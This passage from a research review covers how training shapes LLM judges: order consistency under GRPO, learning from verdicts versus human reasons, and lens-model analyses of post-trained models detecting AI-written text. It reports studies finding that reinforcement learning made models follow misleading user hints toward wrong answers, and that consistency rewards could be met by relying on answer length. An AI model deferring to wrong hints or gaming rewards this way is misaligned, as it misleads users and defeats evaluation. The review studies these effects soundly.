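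The supervised judge became clearly less consistent than the model it was trained from, even though it learned from written reasoning as well as verdicts. This agrees with the earlier calculation that imitation should produce less consistent verdicts than outcome reward. It isn't a clean test, though, because the supervised judge learned to reproduce another model's writing, and Xu and colleagues suspect that this unfamiliar style caused some of the drop in consistency.

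Even the order-invariant judge's verdicts varied randomly from one sample to the next. Taking a majority vote over about 30 sampled verdicts raised the share of JudgeBench pairs it got right in both orders from 56.9% to 64.9%. So part of its remaining sensitivity to order was probably ordinary variation between lines of reasoning.

### Does correctness reward harm consistency or fail to supply it?

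Researchers might add consistency rewards because correctness rewards make judges less consistent, or because correctness rewards don't make them consistent enough. J1 and J4R support the second explanation.

When a judge can't tell which of two answers is better, it could always pick the first, pick at random, or pick the longer one. The table shows the average reward for each policy, assuming length is unrelated to quality.

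| Policy | Reward for each correct verdict | Reward only if right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the first answer | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pick at random | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A correctness reward doesn't favour any of these policies, so a judge can keep whatever habit it started with. Rewarding a judge only when both verdicts are right favours picking the same answer in both orders, even for a worthless reason. A judge might learn to do this by relying on length, which would make it like Maria rather than Tom. This could explain why the consistency reward in J1 led to almost equal increases in pairs judged correctly in both orders and pairs judged wrongly in both. The researchers didn't check which cues the judge used on those pairs.

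With GRPO, a judge also learns nothing from a pair if it always picks the first answer, because all its attempts in a given order earn the same reward. Comparing attempts across the two orders does give the wrong verdicts a negative advantage. But when Xu and colleagues used only this comparison, consistency hardly changed, at 69.4% on JudgeBench and 68.6% on ReasoningJudgeBench. They argue that the judge also needs the comparison within each order, so that a rare success in its weaker order gets a larger advantage.

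One result does resemble the human finding. EvalPlanner, another 8B Llama judge, was trained on the same pairs as J1, but by preference optimization. It changed its verdict when the order of the responses was swapped on only 25.7% of the PPE Correctness pairs, compared with about 37% for the J1 judges that earned a reward for each correct verdict. This counts in favour of the milder human claim, that outcome feedback makes people less consistent than other training would. However, EvalPlanner was also wrong in both orders on about 32% of the pairs, against 22% for those J1 judges, and it was less accurate overall. In J4R, preference optimization produced the less consistent judge. Together, the comparisons give quite good reason to think that correctness reward does too little to make judges consistent across orders, but little reason to think that it makes them less consistent.

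Correctness training reduced changed verdicts in both studies. Whether those changes count as poor control or poor matching depends on how the analyst treats order. Neither study tested whether judges also became more consistent across paraphrases or repeated runs.

### Rewarding a judge for agreeing with itself

Judges can also contradict themselves when they check rules together and then one at a time. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether chatbot responses broke any of 57 rules, adapted from OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and then asked about each rule in a separate conversation. The two procedures should agree on whether a response broke any rule.

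The answers conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of the 500 scenarios with only two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. In one scenario, a chatbot reassured a parent about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old. When Claude Haiku 5.5 considered only the rule against giving regulated advice, it found a violation, but when it considered the full set of rules, it found none.

Some of the increase with the number of rules may be simple arithmetic. If a judge wrongly reported a violation 1% of the time for each rule, asking about 57 rules separately would produce at least one false alarm in 44% of scenarios. But false alarms don't explain the whole pattern. Liao and colleagues also compared verdicts on individual rules and found a statistically significant change for 65% to 79% of them, depending on the model. These changes amount to a bias because the judge was almost always more lenient when it saw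 the full set of rules.

The researchers then trained one of the models, Gemma 4 31B, with GRPO. For each scenario, they collected the original model's verdicts on the separate rules and worked out what verdict these implied for the full set. The reward was higher when the model's verdict on the full set was more likely to match the implied one. On new scenarios, the rate of conflict fell from 0.71 to 0.38. The trained model changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the full set but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules, so it mostly moved towards its own rule-by-rule judgments. The average length of its reasoning also rose from about 1,600 tokens to 2,200.

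This shows that reinforcement learning can teach a judge to be more consistent when it is rewarded for consistency. We can infer little from it about correctness rewards, because Liao and colleagues had no correct verdicts to use. The training target came from the model's own judgments, so if the model misunderstood a rule when considering it alone, training would spread that misunderstanding to its verdicts on the full set of rules.

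Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, rewarded another kind of self-agreement. Their judge sometimes scores a single answer and sometimes compares two, and its last stage of training rewards it when the scores and the comparison agree. They argue that developers should train for consistency directly, but usually expect it to emerge from training. Without this last stage, the judge's agreement with human labels fell from 76.8% to 74.5% on one test set, and by 2.0 and 2.7 points on two others. But they didn't test a judge whose final stage was equally long but rewarded correctness, so shorter training may explain part of the drop.

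### Learning from verdicts or from reasons

The studies so far are about how steadily a judge decides, while Hong and colleagues asked whether verdict-only training teaches a judge to use the right criteria. They separate how a judge chooses and weights criteria from how rigorously it applies them. Choosing criteria roughly resembles matching, and applying them rigorously roughly resembles control.

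The researchers used a collection of answer pairs in which people had recorded a preference and a reason for it, in one or two sentences. They trained one judge on the preferences alone, using GRPO, and another on the reasons, using a method called self-distillation. In this method, the same model acts as both teacher and student, but only the teacher is given the human reason. The student writes a judgment, and training moves the probabilities it gives to possible next words, at each word, towards the teacher's.

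Suppose a person preferred one answer because the other got a date wrong. If the student model is about to list "originality" as its first criterion, the teacher model gives more probability to "accuracy", which corrects the student at the point where it chooses the criterion. GRPO would only have changed the credit for the whole judgment, based on whether the verdict was correct.

Hong and colleagues confirmed that the corrections concentrate in the passages where the judge names and defines its criteria. These passages made up 16.7% of the judge's tokens but 44.4% of the total difference between student and teacher. When the researchers gave the teacher a reason from a different pair, it favoured criteria less similar to those that had decided the preference.

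Hong and colleagues also found that ignoring most of the corrections helps. Seeing the reason makes the teacher more certain about some words and leads it to consider more alternatives for others. Their best judge learned only from the 30% of words where the teacher's certainty rose least or fell most. They suspect that the other corrections lead a judge to memorize particular names for criteria. The table compares this judge with the one that learned only from verdicts, at two model sizes.

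| Type of question | 4B, verdicts only | 4B, reasons | 30B, verdicts only | 30B, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 68.9% | 78.0% | 74.1% | 80.5% |
| Factuality | 62.7% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 79.2% |
| Focus | 75.8% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 85.7% |
| Code | 73.8% | 75.9% | 79.7% | 80.1% |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 94.0% | 94.1% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 86.3% | 84.2% | 87.4% | 84.2% |

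Learning from reasons helped by 2 to 9 points on the first three types, which Hong and colleagues call subjective. In mathematics and code, the judge that learned only from verdicts was roughly as good and sometimes better. Each 30B judge also chose the best of eight pieces of creative writing for each prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the chosen pieces with reference answers. It preferred the chosen pieces 63.2% of the time when the judge had learned from reasons and 55.6% when the judge had learned only from verdicts.

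### Is this a failure of matching?

The judge trained only on verdicts fell behind on chat tasks but not in mathematics, which suggests poor matching rather than careless or erratic judgment. In mathematics, everyone agrees that the correct solution should win, so a judge fails mainly by checking the work badly. If verdict-only training made judges careless or erratic, it should have hurt them there too. In chat, a judge can check everything carefully and still go wrong by giving too much weight to tone or thoroughness.

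But Hong and colleagues measured accuracy, and in the lens model equation low accuracy can come from a low G or a low R_s. A judge can also choose its criteria inconsistently from run to run. Two judges could each be right on 75% of chat pairs for different reasons. One might always give tone too much weight and get the same quarter of the pairs wrong every time. The other might put tone first in a random quarter of its runs and be wrong whenever it does. Both have trouble with criteria, but only the first has a matching problem. A majority vote over five runs would leave the first judge at 75% and raise the second to about 90%.

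The researchers sampled only one verdict per pair, with some randomness, so their results can't separate these possibilities. A simple follow-up would sample ten verdicts per pair from each trained judge and compare the majority verdicts. If the gap on chat stayed the same, wrong weights would be the better explanation. If it mostly closed, the judge trained on verdicts was probably switching between criteria.

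The division into subjective and objective tasks is also debatable. Hong and colleagues count factuality as subjective because the judge has to put accuracy ahead of persuasive writing. But a judge could put accuracy first and still miss a false claim, which would be an error in applying its criteria.

There is also no sign that verdict-only training did any damage. The main comparison doesn't include the untrained models, so verdict-only training may have improved judgments of chat, but less than training with reasons did. Many of the experiments that compared outcome feedback with cognitive feedback in people had the same weakness.

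The kind of information used in training also matters. For the 4B model, Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment with detailed scoring guides that Claude Opus 4.8 had written for each pair, about eight times as long as the human reasons. The best judge trained on these guides beat the verdict-only judge by 8 points on chat, but by only 3 points on factuality, and it was slightly behind on focus. The researchers suggest that the guides included criteria that had little to do with the preference. If so, training a judge on the cue that decided each case helps more than training it on a long list of possible cues.

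J4R offers another hint that training changes which cues a judge favours. After order-invariant training on mathematics and logic, the judge built from CompassJudger became less accurate at comparing answers for helpfulness and harmlessness (from 83.3% to 77.8%) and at comparing long answers to open questions (from 70.0% to 67.7%), but more accurate at comparing summaries (from 64.2% to 66.9%). This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the judge had learned to rely mostly on correct reasoning. However, a judge built from a general-purpose model, which was much weaker before training, improved on all three.

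### Reinforcement learning without worked examples

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *JudgePanel* that judges trained only by reinforcement learning do worse than similar-sized judges that first learned from examples. Their comparison includes just two judges trained only by reinforcement learning, the 3B and 7B versions of a model called JudgeLRM, so it is weak evidence that verdicts alone are a poor way to teach judgment.

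| Judge | Training | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM-3B | Reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 64.1% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Reinforcement learning | 55.8% | 76.3% | 66.5% | 37.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | Supervised | 55.8% | 88.4% | 69.2% | 37.3% |
| CompassJudger2-7B | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 63.4% | 89.2% | 75.3% | 40.3% |

JudgeLRM-7B is far behind ArmoRM-8B on RewardBench, slightly behind on RM-Bench, and level or slightly ahead on the other two. ArmoRM is a different kind of judge because it gives a score without writing out its reasoning, and the models also learned from different data. Xu and colleagues reported that JudgeLRM-7B had persistent trouble with output formats, which could lower its scores for reasons unrelated to judgment. The table can't show what reinforcement learning did to any of these models.

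In Qian and colleagues' own training experiments, which are better controlled, training on reasons also worked better than training on verdicts alone. They had several strong models discuss pairs of answers, kept about 8,500 discussions that ended in the correct verdict, and then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and resists differences in style, the original model scored 74.5% or less in every reported version. Supervised training on verdicts alone raised the score to 76.3%, training on one model's reasoning to 77.6%, and training on the full discussions to 83.8%. On RewardBench, the same three kinds of training gave 87.8%, 88.1% and 89.5%.

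Style should carry little weight in most of these comparisons, so the larger gain on RM-Bench is what we would expect if training on the discussions helped the model weigh cues better. But the model trained on verdicts learned by imitation, without any reward, and didn't practise reasoning before it answered. The advantage of training on discussions may come as much from practice at reasoning as from learning which cues to trust.

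## What does post-training do to the way models weigh cues?

Post-training can change which cues a model's answers follow, sometimes so much that valid cues shift the answers in the wrong direction. In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock compared models before and after post-training and found that most of the change came from imitating example conversations, not from reinforcement learning. But Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that reinforcement learning made models rely more on misleading hints. Both results are mainly about matching, and there is much less evidence about control.

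### Human or AI?

Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI wrote each of several German texts. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words each, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. Students wrote 61 of the chat messages for the study, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the others to sound like a private group chat. The students never published their messages, so no model could have memorized them.

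Laubrock gave the same prompt to each of the six base models, which had 4 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma 3 in two sizes, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5), and to its final post-trained version. Each text's score compared the probabilities the model gave to the answers "AI" and "human". Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well these scores separate AI texts from human texts. If we pair an AI text with a human text, the AI text is equally likely to score as more or less AI-like when d′ is 0. It scores as more AI-like in 76% of pairs when d′ is 1, and in 24% when d′ is −1. A constant lean towards one answer doesn't affect d′.

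Post-training lowered sensitivity in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average fall was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. After a fall of that size, a model that started at chance would score the AI text higher in only about 40% of pairs. The effect varied by model. Sensitivity fell by about 0.6 in Gemma 3 4B and hardly at all in OLMo 3. Only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with all three prompt wordings Laubrock tried.

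The models' internal states carried information about who wrote the texts, but the models made little use of it in their answers. Laubrock trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict authorship from those internal states. The probes' typical sensitivity was 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. A classifier that only counted words did about as well, so the texts themselves contained useful cues.

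These results describe graded preferences rather than verdicts. The verdicts often barely varied. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same verdict, either "human" or "AI", on more than 95% of the texts.

### Weights that point the wrong way

Laubrock also fitted the lens model equation to the chats, using the 34 text properties mentioned earlier as cues. In most base models, cross-validated G was between −0.28 and −0.04. After post-training, it was −0.49 in Gemma 3 4B and −0.58 in Gemma 3 12B. Supervised fine-tuning alone brought Apertus's G to −0.57. Qwen3's G was already −0.53 in the base model and ended at −0.61. OLMo 2's G instead rose to +0.37 after supervised fine-tuning.

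A negative G means that a judge's weights, taken together, push its judgments in the wrong direction. The AI messages had more verbs, more adverbs and longer sentences, while the students' messages had more adjectives and longer words. Most of the post-trained models treated adjectives, nouns and long words as signs of AI. In Gemma 3 12B, the correlation between a message's share of adjectives and the model's AI score rose from −0.06 to +0.27.

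Better control (a higher R_s) makes a judge with a negative G less accurate. If R_e is 0.50, G is −0.60 and C is zero, raising R_s from 0.50 to 0.90 lowers achievement from −0.15 to −0.27. Averaging many judgments would also lower achievement, because it would remove the scatter that weakens the effect of the wrong weights. Maria's G of 0.70 is far from this case, since a grader with a G of −0.60 would have to give lower marks for good arguments.

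The same weights might suit other texts. Probes that Laubrock trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chats in the wrong order, with a typical sensitivity of about −0.5 in the Gemma and Qwen3 models. The same feature can indicate AI writing in a news article and human writing in a chat message, so G depends on both the judge and the set of cases. Laubrock suggests that the models may have picked up an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and elaborate, but couldn't test this in the study.

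Larger models may not share the problem. In pilot tests on the chats, Claude Opus 4.6 rated the AI message as more AI-like in 69% to 90% of pairs, depending on the prompt, compared with 20% to 34% for GPT-5.4-mini.

Post-training also raised G in one model and lowered it in another on a second task, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Laubrock used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half by guests and half by paid writers who had never stayed there. With 15 cues, G fell from 0.83 to 0.26 in Gemma 3 4B but rose from 0.17 to 0.53 in Qwen3. After post-training, all the models Laubrock analysed treated long, detailed reviews as genuine, although length and detail had almost no validity. They also ignored the most valid cue, the use of "I" and "my".

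The base models tended to treat positive reviews as more credible than negative ones, and this bias explained 41% to 90% of the variance in their judgments. Post-training reduced that share to between 2% and 32% in every model except OLMo 3. This was one of the biggest changes in the reviews, but G couldn't reflect it because Laubrock had adjusted the 15 cues to remove any information about whether a review was positive. Unless the analysis adjusted the judgments too, losing the bias would raise R_s, so a model that had become less biased would appear to have become more consistent.

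### Which stage changed the answers?

The developers of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus released a version of each model from every stage of post-training. The table shows sensitivity for cases where supervised fine-tuning clearly changed it and where Laubrock or the final comparison includes all three values.

| Model and texts | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
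| OLMo 2, textbook summaries | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| OLMo 2, newspaper segments | −0.14 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| OLMo 2, chats | −0.07 | +0.38 | +0.28 |
| Apertus, textbook summaries | +0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Apertus, chats | −0.23 | −0.73 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 3 (reasoning version), newspaper segments | +0.60 | +0.08 | +0.04 |

The later stages had little effect on sensitivity. On the textbook summaries, reinforcement learning moved OLMo 2 from −0.46 to −0.44 and Apertus from −0.04 to 0.00. The conversational version of OLMo 3 was an exception. Its sensitivity on the chats fell mainly during preference optimization, from −0.09 to −0.30.

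Laubrock's results don't establish that outcome-only reward leaves cue weights unchanged. Fine-tuning had already changed these models before reinforcement learning began, and Laubrock doesn't report G for the later stages of OLMo 2 or Apertus. OLMo 3 RL-Zero would be a better test because it had reinforcement learning without any supervised fine-tuning. Laubrock lists it among the models but reports no result for it.

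Gupta and colleagues looked at the reinforcement-learning stage more directly, using a different kind of cue. They gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong option without real evidence for it, such as a user saying "I think the answer is B" or a fake earlier answer from the model. They measured how much a hint raised the probability of the wrong option, using only questions that the model answered correctly without it. They tested OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, another open model, just before and just after a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

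Hints had more influence after that stage in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant. The increases ranged from about 1 to 12 percentage points, and from 4 to 12 in OLMo 2 7B, which Laubrock also studied. The exception was the largest Tulu model, but its reinforcement learning had barely changed its parameters. Confidence on the questions without hints didn't change reliably, so the models probably hadn't just become more confident overall.

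This is a warning sign for matching, because the hints deserved no weight in these questions and the models came to give them some. But at that point the study had no comparison models given the same amount of other training, so it can't show that the reward itself caused the change. The study also used only wrong hints. Real users are often right, and the weight a hint should get depends on how often such hints are right. When the researchers reduced a small Gemma model's attention to a hint, they removed 75% of the harm from wrong hints and 76% of the benefit from correct ones.

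Most of the pretrained models already followed hints in plain text, so the tendency began before post-training. Fine-tuning one of them on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing hints, was enough to produce the behaviour in chat format. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that post-training more than doubled the effect of the components in Llama 3.1 8B that carry a user's stated opinion, while hardly changing the effect of those that retrieve the answer. That comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show which stage caused the increase.

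Tulu 3 8B switched to the hinted answer less often when it reasoned before answering. The rate fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic questions, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. Reasoning may have helped more with arithmetic because a model can recompute a sum but can't work out most facts from the question.

Other biases hardly change during reinforcement learning. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) gave a small OLMo 2 model a test of social stereotypes, where a score of 0.5 means no preference for the stereotyped sentence. The model scored 0.591 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.599 after preference optimization and between 0.594 and 0.598 over 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning.

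### Noticing a cue and using it

Laubrock's probes suggested that the useful information was still in the post-trained models. To find out what had changed, Laubrock ran the base and fine-tuned versions of a model on the same prompt and copied internal states from one to the other. On the textbook summaries, sensitivity was 0.43 for the Apertus base model and −0.04 for the fine-tuned model. Replacing the fine-tuned model's states for the words of the text with the base model's, halfway up the network, left sensitivity near chance, at −0.11. Replacing its states for the question and answer cue after the text raised sensitivity to 0.41.

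So by the middle of the network, the difference was in how the model used the text to answer the question. In the lower layers of Apertus, though, part of the difference was in the states for the text itself.

Tuning can also give weight to a cue that the base model ignored. In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a pretrained model's internal states already encoded how a moral question was framed, but the framing affected its judgment only after instruction tuning. In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), tuning made models harder to sway with a bare contradiction, but a coherent false passage could still persuade them.

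*What Counts as Evidence?*, an October 2026 benchmark of 500 invented scenarios, shows most clearly that noticing a cue is different from using it. In one test, two sources disagree. One source's earlier reports were right 7 times out of 8, and the other's 4 times out of 8. The researchers asked each model, in separate conversations, which source had the better record and which claim the model itself supported. They then swapped the two records and kept everything else the same. The table shows results for 300 closely matched scenarios. The last two columns show how much the swap changed the model's choices.

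| Model | Identified the better record | Swapping the records | Changing the order of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 8 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 1 point | 44 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points | 2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 6 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 1 point |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0 points |

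If only two claims are possible and nothing else favours either, the claim from the better source is right 7 times out of 8, so the best policy is to follow that source every time, as GPT-6 Sol did. Qwen3.5-27B almost ignored the records and responded strongly to the order of the reports, though the order gave no information about who was right.

This resembles Hammond and Summers's distinction between having knowledge and using it, but poor control isn't necessarily the fault. A model can name the better source and still, with perfect consistency, give that source's record no weight. In the lens model, this is a matching problem, because G depends on the weights a judge uses, not the ones it could describe. The published effects are averages, so they could hide opposite changes that cancel out.

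The weights also depended on the prompt. In Qwen3.5-27B, across all 500 scenarios, restating the relevant facts just before the decision raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 point to 26. Organizing the facts by source added nothing, but a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64 points. The rule worked rather like task information in the human experiments. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect never exceeded 1 point. Adding irrelevant text of similar length also reduced Qwen3.5-27B's sensitivity to the order of the reports, from 42 points to 16, so a measured cue weight can depend on text unrelated to the cue.

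The benchmark doesn't include base models, so it can't show whether post-training produced these differences. Its scenarios are also artificial, and the researchers tried the prompt changes on only three Qwen models.

### Training labels can set the direction

Post-training can also make a model's judgments more accurate. Laubrock asked the models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, but the Apertus base model's answers tended to rate false statements as truer than true ones, with a sensitivity of −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, its sensitivity rose to 4.54, the highest value the test could measure. OLMo 2's sensitivity improved from 0.80 to 3.36.

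The training data may explain the improvement. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true, and Laubrock found none to judge whether a text was written by a person or an AI. The search could have missed requests with unusual wording, and it can't show which examples caused the improvement.

Laubrock therefore ran the training experiment described in the section on measurement, adding about 2,000 judgments of news texts to 20,000 ordinary conversations. The table shows the sensitivity of OLMo 2's answers after training with different labels.

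| Test texts | Correct labels | Labels following a stereotype | Random labels | Unrelated yes-or-no task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts like those in training | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chats | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels made the model much better on news and textbook summaries but worse than chance on chats. It had learned what distinguishes AI-written news, and in chats those cues led it to the wrong answer. Laubrock checked this message by message, using a probe trained only on news in the base model. Across the 300 chats, the probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels.

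The stereotyped labels marked the more formal half of the texts as "AI", regardless of who or what wrote them. They improved the answers on the textbook summaries, where the AI texts were more formal. On the newspaper segments, where the AI texts were less formal, the answers got worse, though not reliably.

These models resemble Maria more than Tom. The labels were correct, but the model still carried the wrong weights over to a new kind of case. Each added example contained only a text, the question and a one-word answer, so the model had to learn for itself which cues were useful, much as people do with outcome feedback. A model rewarded for correct verdicts would have to do the same, but Laubrock trained by imitation and didn't test this. The experiment also doesn't explain why the official post-training lowered sensitivity, because a version trained on the 20,000 conversations alone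 didn't show the same drop.

Showing the models correct answers in the prompt helped somewhat. Two examples hardly helped, but with 16 labelled examples before each text, sensitivity rose reliably in 8 of 11 conditions on the chats and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. On the chats, sensitivity rose from −0.21 to +0.48 for the base version of Gemma 3 4B and from −0.72 to −0.27 for the post-trained version, which remained less sensitive than the base version.

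### Did control change too?

Laubrock calculated R_s but published no values for it or for C, so readers can't work out R_s from the other components. R_s would almost entirely reflect how well the listed cues fitted a stable policy, not how erratic the models were, because scores read from a model's probabilities barely change between identical prompts.

Some indirect evidence suggests that post-training makes models' judgments depend less on the order in which a question names the options. The OLMo 2 base model called 89% of the chats AI-written with the options in one order and none of them with the order reversed. Averaged over the six models, reversing the options moved the threshold for answering "AI" by 1.26 standard deviations before post-training and 0.30 after. Many post-trained models gave one answer to nearly every text, which left the threshold little room to move. But reversing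 the options also changed sensitivity less, by about 0.21 before post-training and 0.12 after. This agrees with the finding that judges trained on verdicts became less affected by answer order, though here the change could come from any stage of post-training.

Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should increase the log-odds of "AI" by 2.77 for every text. In the base models, the log-odds rose by only 6% to 51% of that amount. After post-training, they rose by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount in five of the six models. Part of this difference arises because the post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general.

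After post-training, the models gave the stated share more weight, often far too much, but they applied that weight about as evenly across texts as before. The size of the shift varied more from text to text, but the shifts themselves had also grown. The variation between texts was 18% to 44% of the average shift in the base models and 13% to 32% in the post-trained ones, and this percentage didn't rise in any of the six.
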